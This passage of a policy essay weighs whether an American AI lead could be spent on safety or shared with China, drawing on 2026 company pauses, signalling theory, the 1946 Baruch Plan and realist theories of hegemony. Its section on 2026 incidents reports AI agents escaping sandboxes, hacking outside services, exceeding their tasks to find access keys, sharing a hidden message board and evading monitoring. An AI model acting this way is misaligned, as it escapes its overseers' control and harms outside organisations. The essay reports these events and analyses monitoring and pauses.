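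The American advantage in computing power is larger, and a leader could give up chips instead of months for some safety measures. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. The effect may be larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. But even if the United States lost a fifth of all its computing power this way, its tenfold advantage would still be eightfold.

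This weakens the case for building a longer lead before devoting resources to safety, because the United States can already commit a good deal. Safety work still takes time, though, because extra chips can't replace the weeks people need to understand a worrying test result and decide what to do about it.

### Theft and imitation

Aschenbrenner himself doubted that private companies could protect a lead. He told Patel that they could do much better than they did in 2024, and gave the example of trading firms, which often keep an advantage for years even though someone could give most of it away in an hour's conversation. But he thought only the government could help AI companies withstand the full force of Chinese intelligence. The companies would eventually need data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and staff with intensive security clearance. Rendall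 and colleagues cite other analysts, including Helen Toner, who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

On the public record, imitation has shortened the lead more than theft has. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation cut it roughly in half. Aschenbrenner also expected models that anyone can download to fall behind, and talked to Patel about companies such as Meta releasing models two years behind the frontier. If the forum commenter is right about DeepSeek and Qwen, Aschenbrenner was far off, though others in the discussion disputed that.

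OpenAI's tests of its own defences in September 2026 give some idea of how hard it would be to prevent theft. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. An agent already inside a network has an easier task than a foreign spy trying to get in, but similar flaws could help both.

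OpenAI says it repaired the flaws during the pause. A leader that stops to improve its security loses some time but makes its lead harder to steal. Defenders of the strategy can fairly cite this as a case in which safety work helps protect the lead. Alignment research, however, takes time without making anything harder to steal.

### Noticing the danger

The events of July 2026 count against the assumption that a leader will notice danger in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment, attacked Hugging Face and hacked four other services. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier*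 that for months OpenAI's models had access during training to what was in effect a shared message board, which the company noticed only after the attack.

OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. Detectors now inspect its stronger models' internal activity during tests and training that involve tools, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting anything worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the test or training.

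Outside reviewers also found weaknesses. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, announced in October that one flaw they found in a review earlier that year could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

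OpenAI did better with a danger it was already looking for. Tests before release suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A leader may get good warning of the abilities it has decided to measure but very little warning of behaviour that nobody expected.

### The pauses of 2026

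OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

| | What stopped | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra | Two weeks |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Training in higher-risk environments | Break-ins by its models at three organisations | Several weeks |
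| **OpenAI, autumn** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run during the summer and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into the three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI's autumn pause ended on 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей*, a Russian news report, also connects that pause with the discovery that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site.

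These pauses support the defenders in one respect, because they count against the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. Both companies stopped valuable work while close competitors carried on, and apparently neither was legally ordered to stop. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first.

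The pauses give less support to the idea that a leader would spend months on alignment. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 25 days altogether, about a seventh of the six months Aschenbrenner had in mind. The company used them largely to contain and monitor its models rather than to learn how to give a model the right goals. Most of the pauses also followed incidents, although the warning about Astra is an exception. With a superintelligence, a pause after the first serious incident might come too late.

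The pauses are also weak evidence about whether a country would spend its lead on safety, because other American developers kept working. OpenAI mainly risked its position against Anthropic and Google, and the American lead over China probably shrank by less than 25 days, if at all. A company can be a year ahead of every Chinese developer and still have no time to spare if an American rival is a few weeks behind.

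This difficulty appears in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

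Defenders of lead-then-share strategies can cite the new policy as evidence for their view, since it makes a lead the condition for stopping. Critics can reply that Anthropic withdrew a promise once it became hard to keep. They can add that its closest competitors are American, so even a long national lead over China might not be enough to make it pause. Anthropic did pause some training that summer without the old pledge, so the change hasn't ruled out restraint, but it has left more to the company's judgement.

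In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI goes further than Anthropic's policy by promising to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but adds that broader interventions are required.

### The government's answer

The US government could make all American companies slow down together. It would have even more control under Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a national project would develop the most advanced AI. The president would then largely decide whether to spend the lead on safety. Patel objected in 2024 that this meant trusting whoever held the office, and named Donald Trump as the most likely president in 2025.

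In September 2026 Trump refused to slow down and gave the US lead as his reason. Kumari, citing Reuters, reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and had to keep its advantage. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," he wrote in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote. According to the New York Times article they cite, he thought reining in AI required only a smart president. He still claimed the lead at the Shenzhen summit in November.

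Trump sees being ahead as a reason not to slow down at all. Amodei also wants to keep the lead, but he sees it as a way to allow a longer slowdown later. Kumari reports that he thinks tighter controls on chips and better security could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

The White House did act on safety that month, though not on speed. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Good auditors might help a company notice danger sooner, which would strengthen the defenders' case a little, but the company could legally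 ignore their warnings.

Defenders can reply that a lead of a few months is not the healthy lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. A president who won't risk a short lead might still spend part of a two-year one, and a different president might be more cautious. Both points are reasonable, and events in 2026 can't disprove them. But Trump said that America was winning and should keep winning, not that its lead was too short to spend, and he could make the same argument with a two-year lead.

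Even a cautious president would have reasons to hurry. Aschenbrenner expects a dangerous period in which the United States has superintelligence in its data centres but has not yet built the robots and weapons that would make it secure. China would then have a strong incentive to destroy those data centres. He told Patel that the United States might have to protect them by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did over West Berlin. A six-month delay for alignment research would give China that much longer to attack.

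Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid this with his offer to China, but the offer would reduce the danger of an attack only if Beijing believed the United States would keep its word once it no longer had to.

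## Why good intentions cannot be verified

Beijing could check parts of an American offer without relying on trust, for example by having inspectors count the chips in American data centres. But no inspector can find out what a president will do with the lead once no rival can stop him. Unlike capabilities, which leave physical traces, intentions exist in the minds of a few people, who may disagree or change their minds. Intentions may also be mixed, since a government could sincerely want to give the world better medicine and also want to keep China from writing any of the rules.

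### The pessimistic argument

*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2015) makes the most thorough case that states cannot read each other's intentions. Rosato defines intentions as a state's medium- to long-term plans for threatening or using force. According to his summary for policymakers, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security), only a handful of people know these plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them.

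Outsiders therefore look for indirect evidence, and Rosato finds fault with every kind. A state that only wants security may plan to get it by destroying its rivals. Elected leaders can use secrecy and their authority over foreign policy to get round a peaceful public. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, because that would leave them exposed. International institutions can't make their strongest members obey the rules. Past behaviour is a guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. Aggressive states also have reason to look harmless, and peaceful ones may want to look dangerous to deter attack.

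Rosato considers future intentions even harder to know than present ones, because leaders reconsider their plans when power shifts or new technology appears. A lead-then-share strategy is meant to bring about both. A president who promises to share has never held a decisive advantage, so even he can't be sure what he would do with one.

John Mearsheimer, the best-known realist of this school, concluded in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states should assume the worst about each other and gather as much power as they can. An American who agrees with him has a reason to seek the lead in AI, but a Chinese official who agrees has a reason to ignore any American promise to share the benefits.

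Rosato overstates part of his case when he writes that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Democracies have rarely fought each other, which might reassure Britain or Japan about an American lead, but it wouldn't reassure China, which isn't a democracy.

### Signals a greedy state would not send

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016), are more optimistic about reassurance. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains their reasoning. A state can show that it is peaceful by giving up something that only an aggressor would miss badly, such as the forces it would need for an invasion. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, which a Soviet leader who planned to attack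 the West would have wanted to keep.

Kydd's model shows how large such a sacrifice has to be. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose whether to cooperate. In the version Yoder and Haynes use, a benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. A hostile state's payoffs for these two outcomes are reversed. Either kind gets −1 if the other exploits it, and 0 if neither cooperates. The first meeting matters α times as much as the second, and each state believes the other is benign with probability *t*.

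A hostile state that pretends to be benign in the first meeting loses α, whichever kind of state it meets. In the second meeting it gains 2 if the other state is benign, which has probability *t*, so its average gain is 2*t*. It will therefore reveal itself at once if α is greater than 2*t*. A benign state that cooperates first gains α + 2 if the other state is also benign and loses α if the other is hostile. When *t* is below one half, the risk is worth taking if α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

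Between those two limits, only benign states cooperate, so cooperation proves good intentions. If *t* is one third, the first meeting must matter at least two thirds as much as the second, but less than twice as much. If *t* is one tenth, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much. It never disappears, which is Kydd's main point, but a government that isn't sure how much its rival distrusts it could easily miss the range when it is this narrow.

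The minimum risk a state must take to show goodwill would be hard for an AI leader to accept. If China puts the chance of American goodwill at one in three, the United States has to risk something about two thirds as important as the final settlement. Cheap medicines and free chatbots would fall far short, because a government bent on dominance would gladly provide them while it extended its lead. Kydd's model also assumes that both states can still protect themselves in the second round by refusing to cooperate. A state whose rival had a decisive advantage would have lost that protection.

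Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but much less well than he expected. When trust was low, pairs of benign players ended up in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. These players are a poor substitute for Soviet leaders, but the experiment was designed to favour cooperation, and the players had no military advisers warning them that the other side might be tricking them.

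*Price of Peace* (2020) argues that costly signals mostly persuade the people who need reassurance least. An American concession might therefore reassure the Chinese officials who already wanted an agreement and leave the hawks as suspicious as before.

### What an AI leader could offer

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several costly signals that governments and companies could send about AI. They include public commitments to test models, investment in testing facilities, research to make AI easier to understand, and continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.

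Some of these signals would distinguish a generous leader from a greedy one better than others. Testing facilities would hardly help, because a government that wanted to dominate the world with AI would also want its AI to work. The credibility of public commitments depends on whether the public would punish a leader who broke them, and American voters might not punish a president for keeping an advantage over China. Opening data centres to Chinese inspectors would be more convincing, because a government planning a secret sprint would give up its secrecy at every inspection.

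A leader could go further by putting some of its best computing power in countries that could refuse to give it back, or by letting other governments veto military uses of its most advanced models. A leader that meant to share could still carry out its plan, with some loss of speed and security, while one that meant to dominate would lose much of what it wanted.

Defenders of the strategy can fairly object that these measures would also help spies and weaken the lead that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate. This is a dilemma for Amodei's version, because America could best show China that it will share its advantage by giving up part of it early, whereas his 2024 plan puts military superiority and tighter chip controls first. O'Keefe's plan fares better because the leading states would regulate their own companies as well as everyone else's.

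American signals about democratic AI may reassure Japan but alarm China. CSET also warns that they could alienate partners who don't share democratic values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

### The atomic monopoly

In 1946, while it was still the only country with atomic bombs, the United States offered to give them up under international control. That January, the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the problem. Its board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

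The board thought a simple ban would fail because making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs. Countries would have to rely on each other's word, which would put "an enormous pressure upon national good faith". Inspection alone wouldn't be enough, because the inspectors would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and a single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Countries that suspected each other would also have a reason to start secret programmes.

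The board therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that none had a clear advantage. If a government seized the plants on its territory, its intentions would be clear, and other countries would have time to respond.

The difficulty was the transition, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left its timing to negotiation. The report assured Americans that they would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down, because the existing plants would still be in the United States. In his covering letter, Acheson (1946) added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset and that its government would decide when to stop. He did expect the United States to disclose some theoretical knowledge early, which might save a well-equipped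 rival up to a year out of five. This was a real sacrifice, though much smaller than giving up the bombs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made its terms harder. Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, reported the crucial wording home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after countries had agreed on a system of control, put it "into effective operation" and set punishments for violations. Baruch also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters, which would have prevented the Soviet Union from blocking its own punishment.

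Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order.

| | What happens early | When the United States gives up its bombs |
|---|---|---|
| **Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946** | An international authority takes control of uranium | At a stage left to negotiation |
| **Baruch, June 1946** | Surveyors examine Soviet resources, and controls begin | After the controls are working |
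| **Gromyko, June 1946** | All countries ban atomic weapons | Within three months |

Baruch, for the United States, and Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, each asked the other side to trust his own first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call Baruch's sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets, then abandoned the process and lost little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

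Soviet intentions were no easier to judge. Gromyko told a closed meeting in July 1946 that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November his government appeared to be moving towards the American position. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved.

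The historian David Holloway describes the cables between Stalin and Molotov in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. They show that Molotov was responding to American criticism, but Holloway doesn't think they prove that either man wanted an agreement, and Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb had already begun. The Americans weren't candid either. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 Washington had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

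Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was "overdetermined", because Stalin wanted his own bomb, would not accept foreign inspectors and thought he could catch up. Gromyko said much the same forty years after the offer, adding that Stalin knew Truman would never give up his own weapons. In a 1974 article, Barton Bernstein instead blamed both sides, arguing that neither was willing to take the risks the other required.

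Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), was sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was ready. They refused, so nobody knows how Stalin would have reacted. Historians also disagree about Bernard Baruch's motives. Shane Maddock mentions the view that he designed an obvious propaganda ploy, while others suggest that he wanted to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated.

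The pessimists have the better evidence on Stalin. He might have refused even a generous and credible offer, which limits what critics of lead-then-share strategies can conclude from the case. But even a Soviet government that wanted international control would have had good reason to refuse Baruch's terms, because it couldn't know whether the United States would complete the last step.

A country that leads in AI might find that step even harder. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little to a country's power once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops adding to it. A government that gave up its lead in AI would therefore always be giving up some power.

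### Promises and successors

Even if the Chinese government could establish that an American president was sincere, a later president would probably have to keep any promise about superintelligence made today, because the Constitution limits presidents to two terms. If each new administration had a 90% chance of honouring the promise, there would be only a 59% chance that five in a row would do so.

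American AI policy changed quickly in 2025. On 13 January, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced a rule that divided the world into three groups for sales of AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced limits, which a government could raise by reaching a security agreement with the United States. China remained largely shut out. The rule was a modest version of conditional sharing, with written terms.

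Three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, although the previous year it had sponsored a UN resolution that called for closing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. On 13 May, the administration announced that it would rescind the chip rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so any government that had spent the spring preparing to qualify for more chips had wasted its time. The AI Action Plan, which offered exports to allies, followed in July.

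Several governments had resented their place in Biden's second group, and the new policy let some of them buy more chips. But their access depended on an American election in which they had no vote. Although both administrations wanted the United States to lead in AI, Biden's terms for sharing it lasted four months.

A president can also reverse himself. In April 2025 the Trump administration effectively stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, though the company had designed the chip to comply with earlier controls. In July the administration told Nvidia that sales could resume.

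A treaty would be harder to abandon than a regulation, but it would not bind future presidents completely. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2019 it left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Companies have the same problem. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In 2019 OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn and promised to share the wealth from AI by giving anything above the limit to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, with Sam Altman still chief executive, it removed the limits and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company. The non-profit may end up richer, and two state attorneys general reviewed the change, but the promise was meant to benefit humanity in general, which had no say in changing it.

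### Does the argument prove too much?

Defenders of the strategy can reply that the argument that intentions can't be verified also rules out every alternative to American leadership. If nobody can know a government's intentions, Americans can't trust China either. Xi Jinping removed the presidential term limit in 2018, which makes an early change of leader less likely, but China's policies depend heavily on him and nobody knows who will succeed him. An international body would have directors with plans of their own, and governments break treaties.

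This objection succeeds against Rosato's version. He thinks competition between great powers is practically unavoidable, so a critic who adopts his whole argument has to give up on cooperation too. But critics need only the weaker claim that misplaced trust is more dangerous when the trusted party is more powerful.

Suppose Beijing is 90% confident that the United States will keep a promise. On a scale invented for illustration, China loses 100 if the United States breaks the promise after gaining a decisive advantage, and 5 if inspectors discover the breach early enough for China to respond. The expected loss is 10 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Beijing would have to be 99.5% confident for the promise to be as safe in the first case as it is in the second.

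The same argument applies at least as strongly to a Chinese lead as to an American one. It also applies to an international agency that alone controlled superintelligence, unless its members could stop the agency from abusing its power. It applies less strongly to an agreement that leaves each side able to respond if the other cheats.

### What inspection and shared custody can do

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to check the other's work. Each government needed to know only that the other's missiles were gone, not that its intentions were peaceful. Katzke and Futerman hope that governments could similarly verify a ban on superintelligence projects without having to trust each other first.

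But monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe cite work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement in 1946 that would have given the United States enough information about Soviet work without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. The United States would face a similar problem if Chinese inspectors asked to enter its best data centres.

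Inspectors can establish that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model today, but its owner may start next month. How much this matters depends on how long a cheat would need to gain an advantage that others could not undo. Governments could tolerate considerable doubt about each other's plans if it would take two years, but if a self-improving AI could do it in a few weeks, they might not have time to agree on what the inspectors had found.

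Shared custody can lengthen that time by making a breach obvious and leaving other members with the means to respond, as Lilienthal's board intended. It would probably work less well for AI than for uranium, because a government that seizes a reactor gains only that reactor, while someone who copies a finished model can run it on any suitable computers, and the other members may not notice the copying. Joint control of the chips would therefore be more useful than joint control of the models alone.

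An international authority has to take custody of each country's chips while the other members can still insist on it. If a country waits until it has a decisive advantage, the others have to hope that it will hand its chips over.

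## Realist objections to benevolent hegemony

After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, no country could match American power. Other countries had to rely on American goodwill, and most governments seemed content with that. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" assumes that this arrangement was good enough to make permanent. Its defenders call it benevolent hegemony, in which a dominant state rules the international order for the good of others as well as its own. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the lack of a world government, doubt that a state stays benevolent once nobody can stop it.

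### What hegemony means

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), the realist Christopher Layne describes hegemony as above all a preponderance of power. No other state could seriously fight a hegemon, and its economy dominates all others. It also deliberately uses its power to impose order. It doesn't always get its way, as the United States found in Vietnam, but it gets its way with other states far more often than they do with it.

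Leadership requires only willing followers. Norway led the negotiations that produced the 2008 ban on cluster bombs, though it couldn't have forced any country to sign. Primacy means being the strongest state by any margin, or the policy of remaining the strongest. An empire rules other societies and denies them legal equality.

Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), uses a stricter definition of hegemony than Layne's, in which one state controls how all the others behave abroad. The United States in 1991 was a hegemon in Layne's sense, but by Monteiro's standard it was only the sole great power, because other states could still act independently on matters they cared about. A decisive advantage in AI would bring hegemony in Monteiro's sense.

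Kagan called his best-known essay on American power "The Benevolent Empire", but in *American As Global Hegemon* he rejects the word "empire". The Quincy Institute's *Robert Kagan’s Selective Memory*, a hostile review, treats "hegemony" as his polite substitute for it and mocks his description of American hegemony as "more a condition than a purpose". After 1991, American hegemony was both a condition and a purpose. Layne cites a 1992 Pentagon planning document that made it American policy to prevent new rivals from emerging in Europe and East Asia.

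### The case for a benevolent hegemon

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic version of this argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. In a crisis, some country has to keep buying other countries' goods, go on lending when private investors stop, and rescue banks that run out of cash. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States was unwilling to take over, although it had the money.

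A country that stabilizes the world economy helps every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each government would rather leave the job to another. Only a very large economy gains enough from stability to pay for it alone. Robert Gilpin extended this reasoning to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), arguing that a dominant state can keep the peace in important regions and that other states have an interest in following it because they share the gains. Scholars call this hegemonic stability theory.

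In *The Benevolent Empire*, Kagan (1998) argues that the United States has acted as a benevolent hegemon. It rebuilt the economies of Europe and Japan, which then competed with its own. It risked nuclear attack on its own cities to protect allies overseas. It supplied more than 90% of the troops that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, though its share of the interests at stake was far smaller. Kagan thinks Americans learned from the Second World War that their prosperity and safety depend on other people's. He doesn't claim that they are selfless, but he thinks this kind of self-interest comes close to generosity in practice.

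John Ikenberry explains how a dominant state could make its restraint credible. In *After Victory* (2001) and earlier articles, he describes the order of 1945 as a bargain. The United States joined institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund, whose rules limited it and gave weaker members a say. In return, those members accepted American leadership, and the United States got an order that might last beyond the peak of its power. Because American politics is open, allies could also lobby Congress and anticipate policies. O'Keefe's plan for AI is closer to this bargain than Amodei's because its rules would bind the leading states too.

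Supporters soon wanted to extend the good years. Kristol and Kagan had called for "benevolent hegemony" in *Foreign Affairs* in 1996. The National Interest's *The Present Danger* expressed regret that Washington had not turned its "unipolar moment" into a "unipolar era". Amodei's hope is much the same.

### Why good intentions might not be enough

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of his generation, argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that other states resist dominant power even when its holder means well. His argument has four steps:

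1. No authority above states can protect a weak one from a strong one.
2. Even if the strongest state behaves with restraint today, others can't be sure that it will do so later.
3. Unbalanced power is therefore a potential danger to others, "whoever wields it".
4. Other states respond by balancing, which means building up arms or alliances to offset the stronger state.

Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler provoked coalitions that defeated them. But they were conquerors, so these cases don't show whether states balance against power itself or only against aggression. Stephen Walt thinks states balance against threats, which depend on a state's strength, distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. On this view, a strong state that is distant and friendly might not alarm others.

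Layne replies that most of the items on Walt's list are forms of power. He adds that a government that misjudges one of several great powers can look to another for help, which is impossible when there is only one. He also thinks allies that don't fear invasion may still arm so they can run their own foreign policy, which he calls "leash-slipping".

In *The Great Delusion* (2018), John Mearsheimer argues that a powerful liberal state is tempted to protect rights abroad and replace governments that violate them, because liberals believe that everyone has the same rights. A strong rival would make this too dangerous. Without one, the liberal state tries it and meets resistance, because nationalism makes people oppose foreign rule even when the foreigners promise them freedom. Mearsheimer therefore expects a liberal hegemon to fight more wars because its ideals are sincere.

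Waltz thinks that the absence of danger also makes policy erratic. The United States did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole made it an issue in the coming presidential election, and Waltz believes it then acted mainly to preserve its leadership in Europe. Whether a country gets help from a hegemon may therefore depend on the hegemon's election campaigns.

The British historian E. H. Carr questioned the idea of a common good, arguing in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that the countries best served by an existing order tend to describe it as good for everybody. Victorian Britain sincerely believed that free trade benefited the world, and as the leading industrial power it benefited more than most. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr similarly warned in *The Irony of American History* (1952) that a nation convinced of its own innocence would not notice when it was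 abusing its power.

In a January 1992 speech that Layne quotes, President George H. W. Bush said that other countries regarded American supremacy "with no dread" and that "the world trusts us with power". Many governments did trust the United States, but Bush could not speak for the others.

The dominant country's beliefs can be true even if Carr's argument is right. Free trade did help many countries, and democracy may be good for people whether or not it also suits Washington. But his argument gives outsiders a reason to ask who decides what counts as a benefit. In Amodei's 2024 plan, the coalition makes promoting democracy one condition for receiving the benefits. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026) objects that Amodei confuses autocracy with aggression. A government can repress its own people without threatening its neighbours, and a democracy can attack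 other countries. The distinction is sound, but the article gives far too little evidence for its conclusion that China is more trustworthy than the United States.

Realists are also sceptical of Ikenberry's institutions. In 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted to consult the Europeans "without limiting U.S. freedom of action unduly", according to a document Layne found. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, when the Bretton Woods monetary system no longer suited the United States. Waltz concludes that institutions last in their original form only while they serve the states that created them. Kagan cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis for the opposite view, that Americans in the early Cold War deferred to their allies so often that the allies sometimes seemed to be managing them. Both views could be true if the United States gave way on matters where losing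 would do it little harm.

### Why balancing might fail

Contrary to Waltz's theory, Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance was durable and peaceful because the United States was too strong for anyone to challenge. Great powers had often fought over which of them would lead, and that question was now settled. He saw the main danger as the United States losing interest and withdrawing.

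In a chapter for the 2002 collection *America Unrivaled*, he explained why balancing is difficult. A coalition that restrains a dominant state protects everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. Most governments also worry more about their neighbours than about a distant power, and joining an alliance means giving up some independence.

Wohlforth's example is Europe in May 1811. Napoleon had beaten five coalitions in about fifteen years of war, yet Russia, the only land power still able to oppose him, was helping him against Britain. The coalition that finally defeated him became possible only after his invasion of Russia failed. Other rulers joined once he looked weak enough to beat.

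Wohlforth argues that one state can become so powerful that other states would lose more than they gained by balancing against it. Beyond that point, he argues, further increases in its power make the international system more stable. He thought the United States had easily passed this point. By the estimates he used, it spent $281 billion on defence in 2000 (in 1998 dollars), while Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Japan together spent $214 billion. Russia and China combined spent less than a quarter of the American total.

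Charles Kupchan, a contributor to the same collection, agreed that no hostile coalition would form but doubted that American dominance would last. He expected Europe to become an independent centre of power and American voters to tire of protecting other countries with the Soviet threat gone.

### What happened after 1991

For about a decade, events supported Wohlforth and Kagan. Most major powers cut their defence budgets after the Cold War. Waltz and Layne had predicted that new great powers would soon emerge to offset the United States, and Layne later admitted they were wrong. He thought realists had overlooked how weak the likely challengers were after the Soviet collapse, and how much harder it is to balance against an established hegemon than a rising one.

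China was already an exception. In Wohlforth's own figures, its defence spending rose from $14 billion to $23 billion between 1995 and 2000, while American spending fell from $298 billion to $281 billion. China was still spending only 8% as much as America, so he could reasonably ignore it at the time. Kagan also noticed that China was the one country willing to pay for a larger military role.

Monteiro calculates that the United States, despite its dominance, was at war in 13 of the 22 years after 1989, and that this period accounts for less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its years at war. None of these wars was against another great power, so Wohlforth was right about the kind of war he mainly had in mind. But the record also fits Mearsheimer's expectation that a state without rivals will use its freedom to act.

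NATO's expansion is harder to judge. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999. Waltz warned in 2000 that expansion would strengthen Russian opponents of democracy and push Russia towards China. He also thought the Russians had good reason to fear that NATO would admit former Soviet republics. NATO admitted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2004, and promised in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would eventually join. Russia invaded Georgia that August and seized Crimea in 2014. It launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, weeks after declaring a friendship with China that had "no limits".

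Russia's reaction has possible causes other than NATO expansion, so it supports this prediction less than it appears to. Vladimir Putin has denied that Ukrainians are a separate nation, which would give him a motive for conquest even without NATO expansion. When Finland joined in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, he did not respond with anything like the war in Ukraine. The new members had also asked to join. Waltz himself mentions that Lech Walesa and Vaclav Havel pressed for membership, because Poles and Czechs feared Russia more than the United States. They too were balancing, but against Russia as the nearer threat, as Walt would expect.

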